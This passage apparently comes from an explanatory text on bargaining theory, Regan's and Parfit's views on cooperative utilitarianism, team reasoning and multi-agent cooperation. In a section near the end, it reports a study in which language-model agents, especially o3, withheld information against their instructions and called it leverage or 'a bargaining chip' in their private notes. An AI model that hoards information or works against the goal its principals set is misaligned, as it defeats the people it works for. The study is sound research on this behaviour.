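Contraction independence is the most controversial condition. Suppose Ines and Tomas can each gain 0.75 from an agreement, or one can gain 1 and the other nothing. The Nash solution is (0.75, 0.75). A new pipe then lets Ines gain 1 and Tomas 0.7. This agreement has the highest product of gains, so it becomes the Nash solution and Tomas's gain falls to 0.7, even though the pipe removed no options and a lottery could now give each of them an expected gain of about 0.77.

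Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced contraction independence with *individual monotonicity*, the condition that if the set of possible agreements expands without raising the most the other person could gain, you should not end up with less. They proved that the resulting four conditions lead to a different solution, the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, in which each person gets the same fraction of the most they could gain from any individually rational agreement. With the new pipe, each could gain at most 1, so both get 0.77.

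The *egalitarian solution* instead gives everyone the same absolute gain. This requires comparing gains between people, which the other two solutions avoid.

Kıbrıs compares these rules in a negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country over the tariff that the candidate will charge on imports from the EU. If the talks fail, both get a utility of 0. At a tariff of t, between 0 and 1, the EU's utility is 1 − t and the candidate's is √t. The square root makes the candidate risk-averse, so it values a guaranteed tariff of 25% as much as an even chance of 0 or 100%. The table adds a comparison with the tariff that gives the highest sum of utilities, and shows what happens if we double all the EU's utilities.

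| | Tariff | EU's utility | Candidate's utility | Tariff after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Highest sum** | 25% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 6% |
| **Nash** | 33% | 0.67 | 0.58 | 33% |
| **Kalai–Smorodinsky** | 38% | 0.62 | 0.62 | 38% |
| **Egalitarian** | 38% | 0.62 | 0.62 | 61% |

Doubling the EU's utilities does not change the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. It shifts the solution that maximizes the sum of utilities in the EU's favor, because the EU's gains now carry more weight. It shifts the egalitarian solution in the candidate's favor, because the candidate needs larger gains to match the EU's.

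The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions depend on attitudes to risk. If the candidate's utility were t, both would set the tariff at 50%. Its caution therefore lowers the tariff by 17 percentage points under the Nash solution and 12 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Negotiations may well turn out this way, but it is hard to see why a cautious party deserves a worse deal. The parties also have a reason to misrepresent their attitudes to risk. In Kıbrıs's example, each side does best under the Nash solution by acting as if it were indifferent to risk.

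### Highest welfare or acceptable terms

Maximising a group's welfare is a different task from finding terms that each member can accept, and philosophers have defended each as an account of what ethics requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics*, Richard Braithwaite was the first professional philosopher to apply game theory formally to an ethical problem. In a 1954 lecture, he used Nash's bargaining problem to argue for a particular fair division. David Gauthier later based a theory of morality on rational agreement. His principle, according to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics*, is *minimax relative concession*, which for two people gives the same result as the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

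Under the agreement account, nobody has to end up worse off than they would be without cooperation so that others can gain more. This addresses the complaint that summing welfare ignores the separateness of persons. Members also have a reason to keep to terms that benefit them, which matters when no authority can enforce those terms.

The main weakness of the bargaining approach is that it takes the disagreement point as given. Suppose Vera's crop is dying, and a bucket of Tomas's water would raise her utility from 0 to 10 while lowering his from 5 to 4. She has nothing to offer in return. No agreement makes them both better off, so under the bargaining solutions Tomas keeps his water and her crop dies. The sum, the minimum and the product of their utilities are all higher if he gives her the bucket. Animals and future people, who cannot bargain at all, are in an even weaker position.

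The disagreement point can also give the more powerful party a larger share. If Ines and Tomas can divide 8 units freely and each would get 1 without a deal, Nash's solution gives them 4 each. If Tomas deepens his well so that without a deal he would get 3 and she would get 0, he gets 5.5 and she gets 2.5. Defenders of agreement can reply that bargaining should start from a fair position, such as equal rights to the water. That seems right, but much of the ethical problem is then to choose the starting position, and the bargaining conditions don't help with that.

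The welfare account seems better for working out what we owe people who have no bargaining power. But an agent who accepts it still needs to find terms that others will accept whenever they are free to leave. If Tomas proposes the plan with a total of 8 and Ines refuses, they may end up with 2, though they could have had 6 if both had held back. One compromise, which Kıbrıs mentions, is to maximise the sum only among individually rational agreements.

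### What people consider the best compromise

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested which rule better matches ordinary judgements. They associate the sum with utilitarianism and the product with contractualism, which they describe as an agreement-driven method of deciding. Adults in the United States, taking part through the online platform MTurk, imagined that their local health department had asked for feedback on three proposals. Each proposal would benefit three groups of equal size by different amounts, through shorter waits, shorter journeys, longer lives or cheaper medical visits. The participants chose the "best compromise".

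For example, one proposal cut the cost of a visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the other two. Another cut it by $51 for everyone. The first has a higher sum (203 against 153), and the second has a higher product (132,651 against 10,201). The researchers considered 19,657 scenarios with benefits of 1, 51 or 101, and the two rules disagreed in 162 of them. They showed participants 18 scenarios in which the rules disagreed and 11 in which they agreed.

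Each of the four conditions had 102 participants. One group saw a bar chart in which a proposal's total area represented the sum, one saw a three-dimensional chart in which the volume of a box represented the product, one saw both charts, and one saw only the numbers. Random guessing would give 33% in every cell of the table.

| | Bar chart | 3D chart | Both charts | Numbers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
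| **Rules disagree: chose the higher product** | 76% | 67% | 73% | 54% |
| **Rules disagree: chose the higher sum** | 12% | 18% | 11% | 17% |
| **Rules agree: chose the proposal both favour** | 73% | 64% | 76% | 42% |

The participants clearly favoured the product, even with the bar chart, which should have drawn attention to the sum. The result for numbers alone is less secure, because only 42% of those participants chose the proposal that was best under both rules, which suggests that many found the task hard. In other comparisons, people also preferred the product to the minimum and to a sum with a penalty for inequality.

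The study is weaker evidence about utilitarianism than its title suggests. Dollars and days are not units of welfare, and if each extra dollar matters less to people than the last, a utilitarian may also prefer to cut everyone's costs by $51. Asking for a "compromise" may have encouraged people to look for even divisions. Since every proposal benefited every group, the study did not test people's views of a plan that leaves somebody worse off than before.

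Moore and colleagues also gave the scenarios to language models, replacing the charts with written descriptions of each rule's steps. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 also favoured the product over the sum. But in the simple scenarios where the rules agreed, it chose the option they favoured more often than chance only when the prompt described how to calculate the product. Claude 3 performed similarly, and smaller models were closer to chance. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

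### Cooperative agents with different standards

If reasonable people can disagree about whether to maximise the sum, the product or the minimum, so can the designers of artificial agents. Julian Stastny and colleagues, in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, consider companies that train agents separately and then let them interact. Suppose Ines and Tomas each send a program to book a ticket for one of two concerts, with these utilities:

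| | Tomas's program books Bach | Tomas's program books Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Ines's program books Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ines's program books Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Two Bach tickets give the highest sum of utilities, 5, and two Stravinsky tickets give the highest minimum, 2. Choosing between the concerts with a coin toss that both programs can see gives expected utilities of 3 and 1.5, which have the highest product. If Ines's program maximises the sum and Tomas's maximises the minimum, the programs book different concerts, and Ines and Tomas both get nothing. Neither program is selfish, and each would do well if paired with a copy of itself. Stastny and colleagues call this *normative disagreement*.

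They tested it with four repeated games. Two were social dilemmas with a single obvious way to cooperate, the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game in which agents collect coins on a grid. The other two were the concert game and an asymmetric coin game. In the asymmetric coin game, the agents must reach a cooperation coin together to collect it, and one of them benefits more from it. Each agent can also collect disagreement coins of its own colour alone. Taking only cooperation coins gives the highest total payoff, but under a standard that also counts equality, the disadvantaged agent may take some of its own disagreement coins.

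The researchers used two learning methods. In the first, each agent considers how its behaviour affects what the other learns. In the second, an agent learns a policy that maximises a chosen welfare function and punishes partners that depart from it. The researchers then paired agents that had trained separately.

In the social dilemmas, these pairs typically cooperated. In the two asymmetric games, performance dropped slightly when both agents had the same welfare function and sharply when they had different ones. In the asymmetric coin game, agents sometimes punished a partner's concern for equality because they mistook it for defection. On a scale from 0 (failed cooperation) to 1 (the best result by either standard), agents that maximised the sum scored 0.82 with partners that did the same and 0.12 with partners that also valued equality.

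The proposed remedy is an agent that accepts several welfare functions. It starts with one of them, and if its partner appears to be following another, it picks again at random from its list instead of punishing, though it still punishes real defection. The sum-maximising agents scored 0.69 when they played partners that accepted both welfare functions. In the concert game, the two agents failed to coordinate only if their lists had no welfare function in common.

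However, flexible agents are easy to exploit. If Ines's program accepts both standards and Tomas's accepts only the minimum, they will end up at Stravinsky, and she will get 2 instead of 4. If she expects his program to be flexible, she does better by sending a rigid one, which gets her 4. He has the same incentive, and if both send rigid programs with different standards, they get nothing. So choosing how flexible to be is another bargaining problem. Stastny and colleagues argue more generally that an agent that reaches efficient outcomes with partners following many different standards gives at least some of them an opportunity to exploit it.

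The experiments also assume that each agent knows the other's rewards and that designers can list the acceptable standards in advance. Neither assumption is likely to hold in negotiations between companies that keep information confidential.

### Failures of control and failures of cooperation

The programs at the concert did what their owners wanted, but the result was still bad for the owners. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) calls this kind of failure a problem of cooperation. It distinguishes this from a problem of control, in which an agent doesn't do what its principal, the person it acts for, wants.

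In their example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway, worth 6, and a beachfront road, worth 2. If both take the same road, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beachfront. A car that takes the motorway when its passenger would prefer the view has a control problem. But even if both cars pursue exactly what their passengers want, the motorway is each car's best choice whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3. They would average 4 if they took different roads. The passenger on the beachfront would get only 2, so splitting up is unacceptable for a single trip, but taking turns over repeated trips would give each passenger an average of 4.

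Sourbut and colleagues divide control and cooperation into alignment, which concerns what the players want, and capability, which concerns how well they achieve it. This gives four measures, normally between 0 and 1:

- *Individual alignment* compares an agent's preferences with its principal's. It puts both sets of utilities on a standard scale, then subtracts half the distance between them from 1. Identical preferences score 1 and opposite preferences score 0.
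- *Individual capability* is how far an agent gets from its worst available reply to its best one. If the other car is on the beachfront, a car can get between 0 and 6, so an average of 4.5 would score 0.75.
- *Collective alignment* measures how close the agents' preferences are to the group's average welfare, and gives more weight to agents with stronger preferences. It is 1 only if all the agents have the same preferences. With the distance measure from the paper's experiments, the two cars score about 0.35.
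- *Collective capability* is how much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the highest possible welfare the agents manage to close, after allowing for their individual mistakes. If the cars raise their average from 3 to 3.5, they score 0.5.

The paper proves that perfect control does not guarantee a good outcome. In some games, every agent shares its principal's preferences and always makes its best reply, yet the only equilibrium loses almost all the available welfare. The paper also gives an upper limit on the principals' loss, which rises with misalignment between agents and principals, individual mistakes and the part of the gap that the agents fail to close. The limit also includes a term for differences of scale. Suppose the motorway matters ten times as much to one passenger as to the other, but the cars use the same numbers for both. The two ways of splitting up will then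 score the same, and the cars may send the wrong passenger to the beachfront. Even with perfect control and perfect collective capability, the result is therefore only guaranteed to be Pareto efficient for the passengers.

In simulations of small random games, Sourbut and colleagues varied one measure at a time, holding the others at 0.9, and found that the principals' welfare rose with each. They considered alignment more important than capability in these games, because coordination is relatively easy with only about ten outcomes. They also tried to estimate the measures from observed play. Alignment was much easier to estimate than capability, because agents that always play equally well never show how much better or worse they could have done.

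These measures define welfare as average utility, although the paper notes that other welfare functions would also work. This choice affects which agents count as cooperative. In the worst equilibrium of the concert game, both programs choose at random and average utility is 1, while two Bach tickets give an average of 2.5. Programs that settle on Stravinsky get 2 each, so their collective capability is only 0.67, but theirs would be the best possible outcome if welfare were defined as the lowest utility any agent receives.

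## Why agents who share a goal can still fail to reach it

The concert programs failed because their designers had different ideas of a good outcome. But agents can still end up with much less than they could have had even when they all agree on the joint objective, want nothing else and know what every joint action would produce. Regan (1980) shows this in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* with a game for two agents, Whiff and Poof. Each has a button to push or leave alone, and neither can influence the other's choice. The numbers give the value of the whole outcome, which both agents want to maximize.

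| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff doesn't push** | 0 | 6 |

If neither Whiff nor Poof pushes, the outcome is worth 6. Either of them pushing alone would have lowered it to 0, so each did the best they could given what the other did. Yet they missed the outcome worth 10, which they could have reached by both pushing. This is a common-interest game like the meeting at the gates, but the gates were equally good, while here one way to match is better than the other. Game theorists call this game *Hi-Lo*.

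Whiff's best choice depends on the probability p that Poof will push. Pushing has an expected value of 10p and not pushing has an expected value of 6(1 − p), so pushing is better only if p is greater than 6/16, or 0.375. If each agent thinks the other is less likely than that to push, neither will push, like the hunters who both settled for hares.

### Regan's argument against act utilitarianism

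*Act utilitarianism* is the theory that an act is right if and only if its consequences are at least as good as those of any other act open to the agent in the circumstances. Regan takes no position on which consequences are good, so his argument applies equally to a total of harvests or of free energies:

1. If everyone does what a consequence-based moral theory requires, the group should be certain to get the best outcome it can.
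2. Under act utilitarianism, what the others do is part of each agent's circumstances.
3. When neither agent pushes, each would have made the outcome worse by pushing, so each acts rightly.
4. Both have then done everything act utilitarianism requires, but the outcome is worth 6 and they could have had 10.

Act utilitarianism therefore fails the standard in premise 1. If both push, both also act rightly, and Regan argues that a group's best joint action always satisfies the theory. But a worse joint action may satisfy it too.

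One reply is that both agents should obviously push. Regan agrees, but points out that this doesn't follow from act utilitarianism, which evaluates Whiff's act in light of what Poof actually does. Another reply is that each agent, knowing nothing about the other, should assume the other is equally likely to push or not. Each then expects 5 from pushing and 3 from not pushing, so both push. But this method works only for some payoffs. Suppose the outcome when only Whiff pushes is worth 5 instead of 0. Whiff now expects 7.5 from pushing and 3 from not pushing, while Poof expects 5 from pushing and 5.5 from not pushing. So Whiff pushes, Poof doesn't, and they get 5, which is worse than if both had pushed or neither had.

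A commenter on *Co-operative Utilitarianism* (2010), a blog post about Regan's book, suggests that the problem arises only when the agents can't talk to each other. Regan's answer is that an agreement to push leaves the payoff table unchanged. If both agents break it, each has still done the best thing given what the other did. The agreement helps only if it makes each expect the other to push, and an act utilitarian has no reason to keep it without that expectation. In practice a short conversation would almost certainly work, because people usually take each other at their word, but that habit is not part of act utilitarianism.

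Regan wants a theory to be *adaptable*, meaning that the agents who follow it, however many there are, produce the best outcome they can as a group, given what everyone else does. He proves that no theory that only selects acts can be adaptable, and the two-button example is enough to show why. Any such theory must specify what Whiff should do when Poof doesn't push. If Whiff should push, then a Whiff who follows the theory alone gets 0 when 6 was available. If Whiff should not push, the same must hold for Poof when Whiff doesn't push, so both can follow the theory perfectly by not pushing and get 6 when 10 was available.

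### Parfit's defence

In *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) rejects premise 1. He separates what is *objectively* right, which depends on all the facts, from what is *subjectively* right, which depends on what the agent has reason to believe. Suppose ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, with equal probability. Closing gate 1 saves all ten if they are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B, closing gate 2 does the reverse, and closing gate 3 saves nine in either case. The rescuers should close gate 3, even though one of the other gates would save all ten. So people should not try to follow an objective standard when they decide.

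At the objective level, Parfit thinks act utilitarianism gives the correct verdict on Whiff and on Poof, since neither could have done better alone. A defender can add that the two acted wrongly together. This is no more contradictory than saying that several people are each weak but strong together. Toby Ord makes a similar proposal in a comment on *Co-operative Utilitarianism*, and the reply there is that only individuals make decisions. Parfit would agree, which is why he turns to the subjective level for practical guidance.

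In such cases, each agent has to predict what the other will do. Parfit thinks this is easy because the best outcome is *salient*, meaning that it stands out as the obvious one to aim for. But the salient option isn't always the best one. Suppose two rescuers can save nine people if both go to one place, or ten if both go to either of two other places. Parfit thinks they should go where they would save nine, because it is the only place of its kind. Self-interested people could use the same clue, so using it doesn't require a special moral theory. Parfit admits that agents will sometimes fail, for instance if a credible joker persuades each of them that the other won't push. He blames the joker and argues that acting on the best available evidence is still the best general policy.

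This seems a good defence of act utilitarianism as a theory of what each person ought to do, but it implies that agents who all act correctly may miss the optimum. Their success also depends on whether they find the same thing obvious, which sharing a goal does not ensure.

### Procedures for choosing together

Other philosophers and economists have tried to change how the agents choose. The table shows what several procedures achieve when both agents follow them, and when only Whiff follows them and Poof never pushes. In the second case, the best available outcome is 6.

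| Procedure | Both follow it | Poof never pushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Act utilitarianism** | 10 or 6 | 6 |
| **Rule utilitarianism, with a rule for everyone** | 10 | 0 |
| **Rule utilitarianism, with a rule for its followers** | 10 | 6 |
| **Cooperative utilitarianism** | 10 | 6 |
| **Team reasoning** | 10 | 0 or 6 |
| **Kantian optimisation** | 10 | 0 |

Under *rule utilitarianism*, an agent works out which rule would have the best consequences if everyone followed it, then obeys that rule. The rule here is to push, so an agent who follows it alone loses the 6 available from not pushing. Harsanyi, who defended both rule utilitarianism and the weighted sum, had a more careful version in which rule utilitarians choose one strategy for all rule utilitarians and treat everybody else's behaviour as fixed. If Whiff knows that Poof is not a rule utilitarian, the best strategy is not to push.

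Requiring everyone to use the same strategy can still rule out the best outcome. In another of Regan's games, the outcome is worth 4 if exactly one agent pushes, 3 if both do and 0 if neither does. If each agent independently pushes with probability q, the expected value is 8q − 5q², which peaks at 3.2 when q is 0.8. The agents can guarantee 4 only by following a rule that gives them different actions, for example that only the older one pushes.

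Regan's own proposal, *cooperative utilitarianism*, requires a way of deciding as well as an act:

1. Be ready to take part in the best joint plan.
2. Identify the other agents who are willing and able to do the same.
3. Find out what everyone else will do.
4. Work out the best plan for the cooperators, given what the others will do.
5. Do your part.

If both agents follow these steps, they recognise each other and push. If Poof refuses to cooperate, Whiff is a group of one and does what act utilitarianism requires. Regan's proof doesn't apply to this procedure because the procedure covers more than the final act. Not pushing follows the procedure only if Whiff has correctly judged that Poof wouldn't cooperate.

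Most of the difficulty is in the second step. To count Poof as a cooperator, Whiff has to know that Poof counts Whiff as one, which depends on what Poof believes about Whiff, and so on. If each could mistake the other for a non-cooperator and still satisfy the theory, they would be back at 6. Regan therefore develops a longer procedure that agents can complete only if they identify each other correctly. According to Parfit, Regan admits that this is a partial failure because it cannot fully explain how the agents cooperate. His guarantee covers only agents who succeed in following the procedure, not everyone who sincerely tries. The procedure also takes time. A commenter on *Co-operative Utilitarianism* imagines buttons that disappear before the agents have finished identifying each other, so agents who deliberate never push them, while act utilitarians at least have a chance.

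In *team reasoning*, an agent asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what I expect of the others?" Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, illustrates the difference with two footballers who have no time to talk. They have a 10% chance of scoring if the passer plays the ball left and the striker runs left, an 11% chance if both choose right, and no chance if they choose differently. Their coach tells them both to choose right. The passer asks why, since right is a good choice only if the striker chooses it too, and the coach has given the striker no better reason. The coach can't explain why the passer, reasoning as an individual, should choose right, but can tell the pair what they should do together.

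Natalie Gold and Sugden set out team reasoning as an argument: we are members of a group, each of us identifies with it and wants its objective maximised, and one joint action does this best, so each of us should do their part. If Poof doesn't identify with the group, one of the premises is false, and Whiff, if careful, won't draw the conclusion. If Whiff wrongly assumes that Poof does identify with the group, Whiff will push and get 0.

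The economist Michael Bacharach also studied teams in which each member reasons this way only with some probability, w. Suppose a Whiff or Poof who isn't reasoning as a team member never pushes. If those who are team reasoning push, the expected outcome is

10w² + 6(1 − w)²

If they don't push, the expected payoff is 6. Pushing is the better plan only if w, the probability that each agent reasons as part of the team, is above 0.75. Pushing gives 6.64 when w is 0.8, but only 5.44 when w is 0.7, because the risk that only one of them will push is too high. So a good team reasoner doesn't always aim for the best possible outcome, and needs a reliable estimate of how many others are reasoning as part of the team.

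John Roemer's *Kantian optimisation* starts from each agent's own preferences. In its simplest form, you ask which action you would most like everyone to take, then take it. Whiff prefers the 10 from both pushing to the 6 from neither pushing, so Whiff pushes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Ines and Tomas would each prefer 3, 3 to 1, 1, so both would pump sparingly, even if they cared only about their own harvests. Roemer offers this as an account of how people cooperate when they trust each other to reason alike. It doesn't help Whiff respond to Poof if Poof never pushes, because Whiff compares only outcomes in which both act the same way.

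When people's situations differ, Roemer asks whether any of them would want everyone's contribution multiplied by the same factor. If nobody would, the contributions are in *Kantian equilibrium*. This test doesn't require a farmer with a small field to contribute as much as one with a large field. However, if we count pushing as 1 and not pushing as 0, it is also an equilibrium for neither agent to push, since any multiple of zero is zero, so the agents still need some way to get started.

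### The Altruist's Dilemma

The same problem can affect people who want to do as much good as possible with their careers. In *Doing Our “Best”?*, Hayward describes Henry, a graduate who asks a fictional organisation whether he should campaign for political reform or earn money to give to charity. Reform would do more good, but it needs many campaigners and few seem likely to join, so the organisation advises him to donate. Then Henry realises that many able graduates have received the same advice, and that together they might have won the reform. Hayward calls this the *Altruist's Dilemma*.

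Here, treating others' choices as equally likely makes matters worse. Suppose reform would do 200 units of good but requires all ten graduates to campaign, while each graduate who donates instead does 10 units. If Henry gives each of the other nine an independent, even chance of campaigning, the chance that they all will is 1 in 512. His campaigning then does about 0.4 units of good in expectation, compared with 10 from donating. If the others reason the same way, they all donate and do 100 units of good instead of 200. For campaigning to be worthwhile, Henry must think each of the others is at least 72% likely to join.

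Hayward concludes that there are two basic kinds of moral reason. Individual reasons favour the act with the best expected result, given what others are likely to do. Team reasons favour doing your part in the best outcome that moral, rational agents could bring about together. He thinks neither kind reduces to the other. Treating other people's choices as fixed ignores that they are also deciding, partly in response to the same reasons. But if Henry ignored predictions of what others will do, he would campaign alone.

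In *Group-Based Reasons for Action*, Christopher Woodard (2003) argues that people can have a reason to do their part in a good group action even when too few others are willing to cooperate. Most defenders of group-based reasons think these reasons apply only if enough others are willing. Woodard uses Bernard Williams's case of George, a chemist who needs work to support his family and is offered a job developing chemical weapons. If George refuses, an equally capable chemist will take the job. Woodard thinks George still has a reason to refuse, because refusing is his part in the best thing chemists could do together, which is to stop this research.

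Individual reasons can also outweigh such a reason, so Woodard's view needn't lead to reckless behaviour. But the view is more convincing for George than for Whiff. George may have other grounds for keeping out of a wicked project, whereas Whiff, by pushing alone, would only reduce the value of the outcome from 6 to 0. If only the joint objective matters, it is hard to see what Whiff's part in an unrealised plan adds.

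Hayward's view doesn't settle whether Henry should follow individual or team reasons when they conflict. Hayward proposes changing the circumstances through organisations, social norms and sanctions, which can make people cooperate by default. Henry can then predict that the others will campaign, and both kinds of reason favour joining them. This is more promising than asking Henry to reason harder, but somebody has to build these institutions, and building them is a joint project with the same structure as the campaign.

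### Teams with a common reward

An engineer who builds both Whiff and Poof can program them both to push. Researchers call such a system *common-reward* or *fully cooperative*, and often let its agents plan or train together before they act separately. This lets the agents choose between two equilibria in advance, but they still do worse by acting separately if each sees something that the other doesn't.

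Suppose two farmers, Ines and Tomas, can each see only their own field, which is equally likely to be wet or dry. Each must open one of two sluices. They should choose the same one unless both fields are dry, in which case they should choose different ones. A planner who sees both fields can always get this right, but the farmers can't, even if they agree on a plan beforehand. For a plan to work whenever at least one field is wet, Ines's wet-field choice must match both of Tomas's choices, and her dry-field choice must match his wet-field choice. All four choices must then be the same, which is wrong when both fields are dry. The best plan succeeds in three of the four cases.

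The number of possible plans also grows very quickly as plans get longer. If each of two agents has two actions and receives one of two signals after each step, a three-step plan must cover seven situations. This gives 128 plans per agent and 16,384 pairs of plans. Five steps give about two billion plans per agent and more than four quintillion pairs. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that no method can find the best pair efficiently in all problems of this kind, even with only two agents. Engineers therefore usually settle for approximations.

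Agents that learn by trial and error can also settle on a poor outcome when failed attempts at a better one are heavily penalised. In a simple example that Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier published in 1998, two learners each choose left, middle or right. Each receives 10 if both go left or both go right, and 2 if both choose the middle. If one goes left and the other right, each receives a penalty, and all other combinations give 0. With a penalty of 100, a learner whose partner is still choosing at random gets an average of −30 from going left or right and 0.67 from the middle. Both learners then have reason to favour the middle, and once they have settled there, neither gains by switching alone. Claus and Boutilier found that heavier penalties made the learners less likely to reach an outcome worth 10.

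Designers can make learners more optimistic, so that the learners give less weight to bad results that a partner's experiments may have caused. But if rewards also depend on luck, an optimistic learner may think a plan is good because of a lucky result.

### Language models that could help at no cost

In all these examples, trying for the best outcome can backfire if the other agent does something else. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, studied a setting without that risk. Ten agents, all running the same language model, worked for an imaginary company for 20 rounds. Their instructions were to maximise the whole system's revenue and cooperate with each other. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four out of 100 pieces of information, most of which other agents held. A public directory showed which agents held each piece.

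Agents could ask for information, send it and submit finished tasks as often as they liked. Sending information carried no penalty, and the sender kept a copy. An agent's own revenue came only from the tasks it submitted, so helping others neither raised nor lowered it. But helping could raise the group's revenue and never lower it, so an agent that wanted to maximise the group's revenue didn't need to predict whether others would help.

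The best policy is for each agent to ask for everything it needs, send whatever others ask for, and submit tasks as soon as they are complete. A task takes two rounds, so ten agents working on two tasks at a time should complete about 200 in 20 rounds. A simple program that followed this policy averaged 204 tasks. Yadav and colleagues ran each of eight models five times and measured their output as a share of that average.

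To separate unwillingness to help from inability to do the work, they also automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one condition, the system sent every necessary request, and the models decided whether to answer. In the other, the system answered every request truthfully, and the models only had to ask for the right information and submit their tasks.

| Model | Normal conditions | Requests automated | Answers automated |
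|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| **o3-mini** | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| **o3** | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| **GPT-4.1-mini** | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the optimum under normal conditions, while o3-mini, a weaker model, reached 50%. Across the eight models, performance correlated only weakly (0.16) with general capability, as measured by users' ratings on Chatbot Arena. Eight models are too few to show that capability is irrelevant, let alone that it makes models less cooperative. All eight date from 2025 and are well behind the current frontier, so newer models may rank quite differently.

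The evidence that o3 withheld information is strong. When the system answered requests for information in its place, o3 performed nearly perfectly, so it was capable of the work. The researchers searched agents' private notes, written before each action, for phrases about withholding information or using it as leverage. They found such phrases in 39% of o3's notes and in none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the setting had no market and would not have benefited from one.

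Yadav and colleagues give the same diagnosis for o3-mini, but the evidence is weaker. Under normal conditions it answered 95% of requests. Its output fell by two thirds when the system made requests on its behalf, which unwillingness alone doesn't explain. It also submitted only 61% of the tasks it was able to complete, down from 95%. The number of automatic requests may simply have overwhelmed it. In the runs whose notes the researchers analysed, o3-mini completed only 27 tasks on average, yet just 0.1% of its notes contained such phrases. So the condition meant to isolate cooperation probably also tested how well a model handles a large number of messages.

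The researchers then tried three changes to the normal conditions. The first spelled out the best policy in the instructions. The second paid the sender a bonus of $1,000, a tenth of the revenue from a task, for each piece of information shared. The third hid the other agents' revenues, public system messages and the agent's own earlier notes. The table shows how much the number of completed tasks changed.

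| Model | Policy spelled out | Bonus for sharing | Information hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | +2% | +1% | +1% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | +6% | −5% | −15% |
| **o3-mini** | +25% | +20% | +29% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | +78% | +47% | +26% |
| **GPT-5-mini** | +99% | +75% | +49% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | +21% | +10% | +4% |
| **o3** | +83% | +191% | +22% |
| **GPT-4.1-mini** | +64% | +20% | +114% |

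Spelling out the policy helped every model, although Gemini 2.5 Pro had little room to improve. GPT-5-mini's output doubled to 77% of the optimum, more than it reached with the bonus, even though the automated conditions had suggested that it was mainly unwilling to share. Hiding information had mixed effects. It more than doubled GPT-4.1-mini's output, but only from 12 tasks to 25, while Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on average, perhaps because it had used the public information to coordinate.

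The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100, which was still about half the optimum. Because the bonus also gave a self-interested agent a reason to share, the improvement doesn't show that o3 had begun to act on the group's goal.

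## When concern for others is partial or one-sided

Whiff and Poof wanted only the best outcome for everyone. Most agents also care about how they do themselves, and many have to deal with agents who are less concerned for others than they are, or not concerned at all. Economists and computer scientists often model such mixed motives with a *concern weight*, w, the share of an agent's objective that goes to the welfare of others.

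The weight comes in two versions. With a *weight on the other*, which suits a pair of agents, each agent minimises

(1 − w) × own cost + w × the other's cost

An agent with w = 0 is selfish. At w = 0.5 it counts both costs equally, so it minimises their total, and at w = 1 it ignores its own cost. With a *weight on the total*, which suits larger groups, each agent minimises

(1 − w) × own cost + w × everyone's total cost

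This total includes the agent's own cost, so an agent with w = 1 weights everyone's cost equally, including its own. For two agents, a weight of 1 on the total is therefore the same as a weight of 0.5 on the other agent's cost.

### How much concern cooperation takes

In the farmers' Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each farmer 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the lone cooperator gets 0. Suppose Ines puts a weight of w on Tomas's harvest. The table shows the value of each outcome under her objective.

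| | Tomas cooperates | Tomas defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ines cooperates** | 3 | 5w |
| **Ines defects** | 5 − 5w | 1 |

If Tomas cooperates, she does better by cooperating when 3 is more than 5 − 5w, that is, when w is above 0.4. If he defects, she does better by cooperating when 5w is more than 1, that is, when w is above 0.2.

Cooperating with a defector takes less concern than cooperating with a cooperator, because her restraint costs her 2 and gives Tomas 3 when he cooperates, but costs her 1 and gives him 4 when he defects. Biologists use a similar test called Hamilton's rule. They expect an animal to help another if the benefit, multiplied by how closely the two are related, exceeds the cost. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014), in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*, cite the rule in support of weighted objectives like these.

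If both farmers have a weight above 0.4, both cooperate. If both have a weight between 0.2 and 0.4, each wants to do the opposite of the other. At w = 0.3, for example, Ines values defecting against a cooperator at 3.5 and mutual cooperation at 3, but she values cooperating with a defector at 1.5 and mutual defection at 1. The game now has three equilibria. In two of them, one farmer pumps freely and the other holds back, and in the third, each cooperates at random half the time. The total harvest is 5 in the first two and averages 4.5 in the third. All three are better than the 2 that selfish farmers get, but the farmers now have to settle who holds back.

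If Ines has a weight of 0.3 and Tomas is selfish, he defects and she cooperates, because her weight is above 0.2. As with the lone altruist, the total is 5 instead of 2, but she gets 0 instead of 1. Her exploitation is an improvement by the sum of utilities but makes things worse by the minimum. A concern weight adds up payoffs, so it cannot represent the judgement that a lower minimum is worse, and an agent that cares about the worst-off needs a different objective.

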